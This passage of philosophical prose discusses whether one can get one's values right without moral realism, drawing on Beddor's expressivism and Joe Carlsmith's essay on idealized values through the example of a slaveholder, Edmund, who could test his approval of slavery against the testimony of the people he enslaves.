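So the realist can explain better than the antirealist what Edmund is afraid of, but is no better at telling him how to find out whether it is true. Beddor's expressivist can say nearly as much as the realist, if Beddor's account of moral confidence succeeds. A realist will still object that low confidence in a moral claim is not a worry about anything unless there is a fact for the claim to match.

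### Carlsmith on getting it right

In an essay on idealized values, Joe Carlsmith also considers how much of the idea of getting one's values right can survive without realism. Carlsmith thinks two modest things remain. People can be mistaken about how to achieve what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to the results of some process or to the attitudes of some imagined version of themselves.

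The second of these gives Edmund a way to test his deepest values. He could decide to stop trusting his approval of slavery if he can't keep it through a year of working in the fields beside the people he owns and hearing what they say when they have nothing to fear from him. If he comes to condemn slavery, he will have been wrong by a standard he chose before he knew the answer. If he avoids the fields because he suspects what he would learn there, he is cheating by that standard.

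In the example, Edmund would come back from the fields still approving of slavery. But he does not know this, and no real person knows that about themselves either. Someone who only seems to be beyond persuasion therefore has a good reason to try the test. This keeps an important part of what people mean by getting it right, which is that an answer can be hard to find and may not be the one they wanted.

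It doesn't give Edmund a standard that he would be mistaken to reject. Carlsmith thinks an imagined self has authority over our values only if we grant it, so Edmund might choose an easier test and ask only his neighbours, who own slaves too. Carlsmith can call this a mistake if Edmund cares about understanding the lives of the people he owns. If he doesn't, the rest of us can condemn the choice, but Edmund has not made a mistake in the sense Carlsmith keeps.
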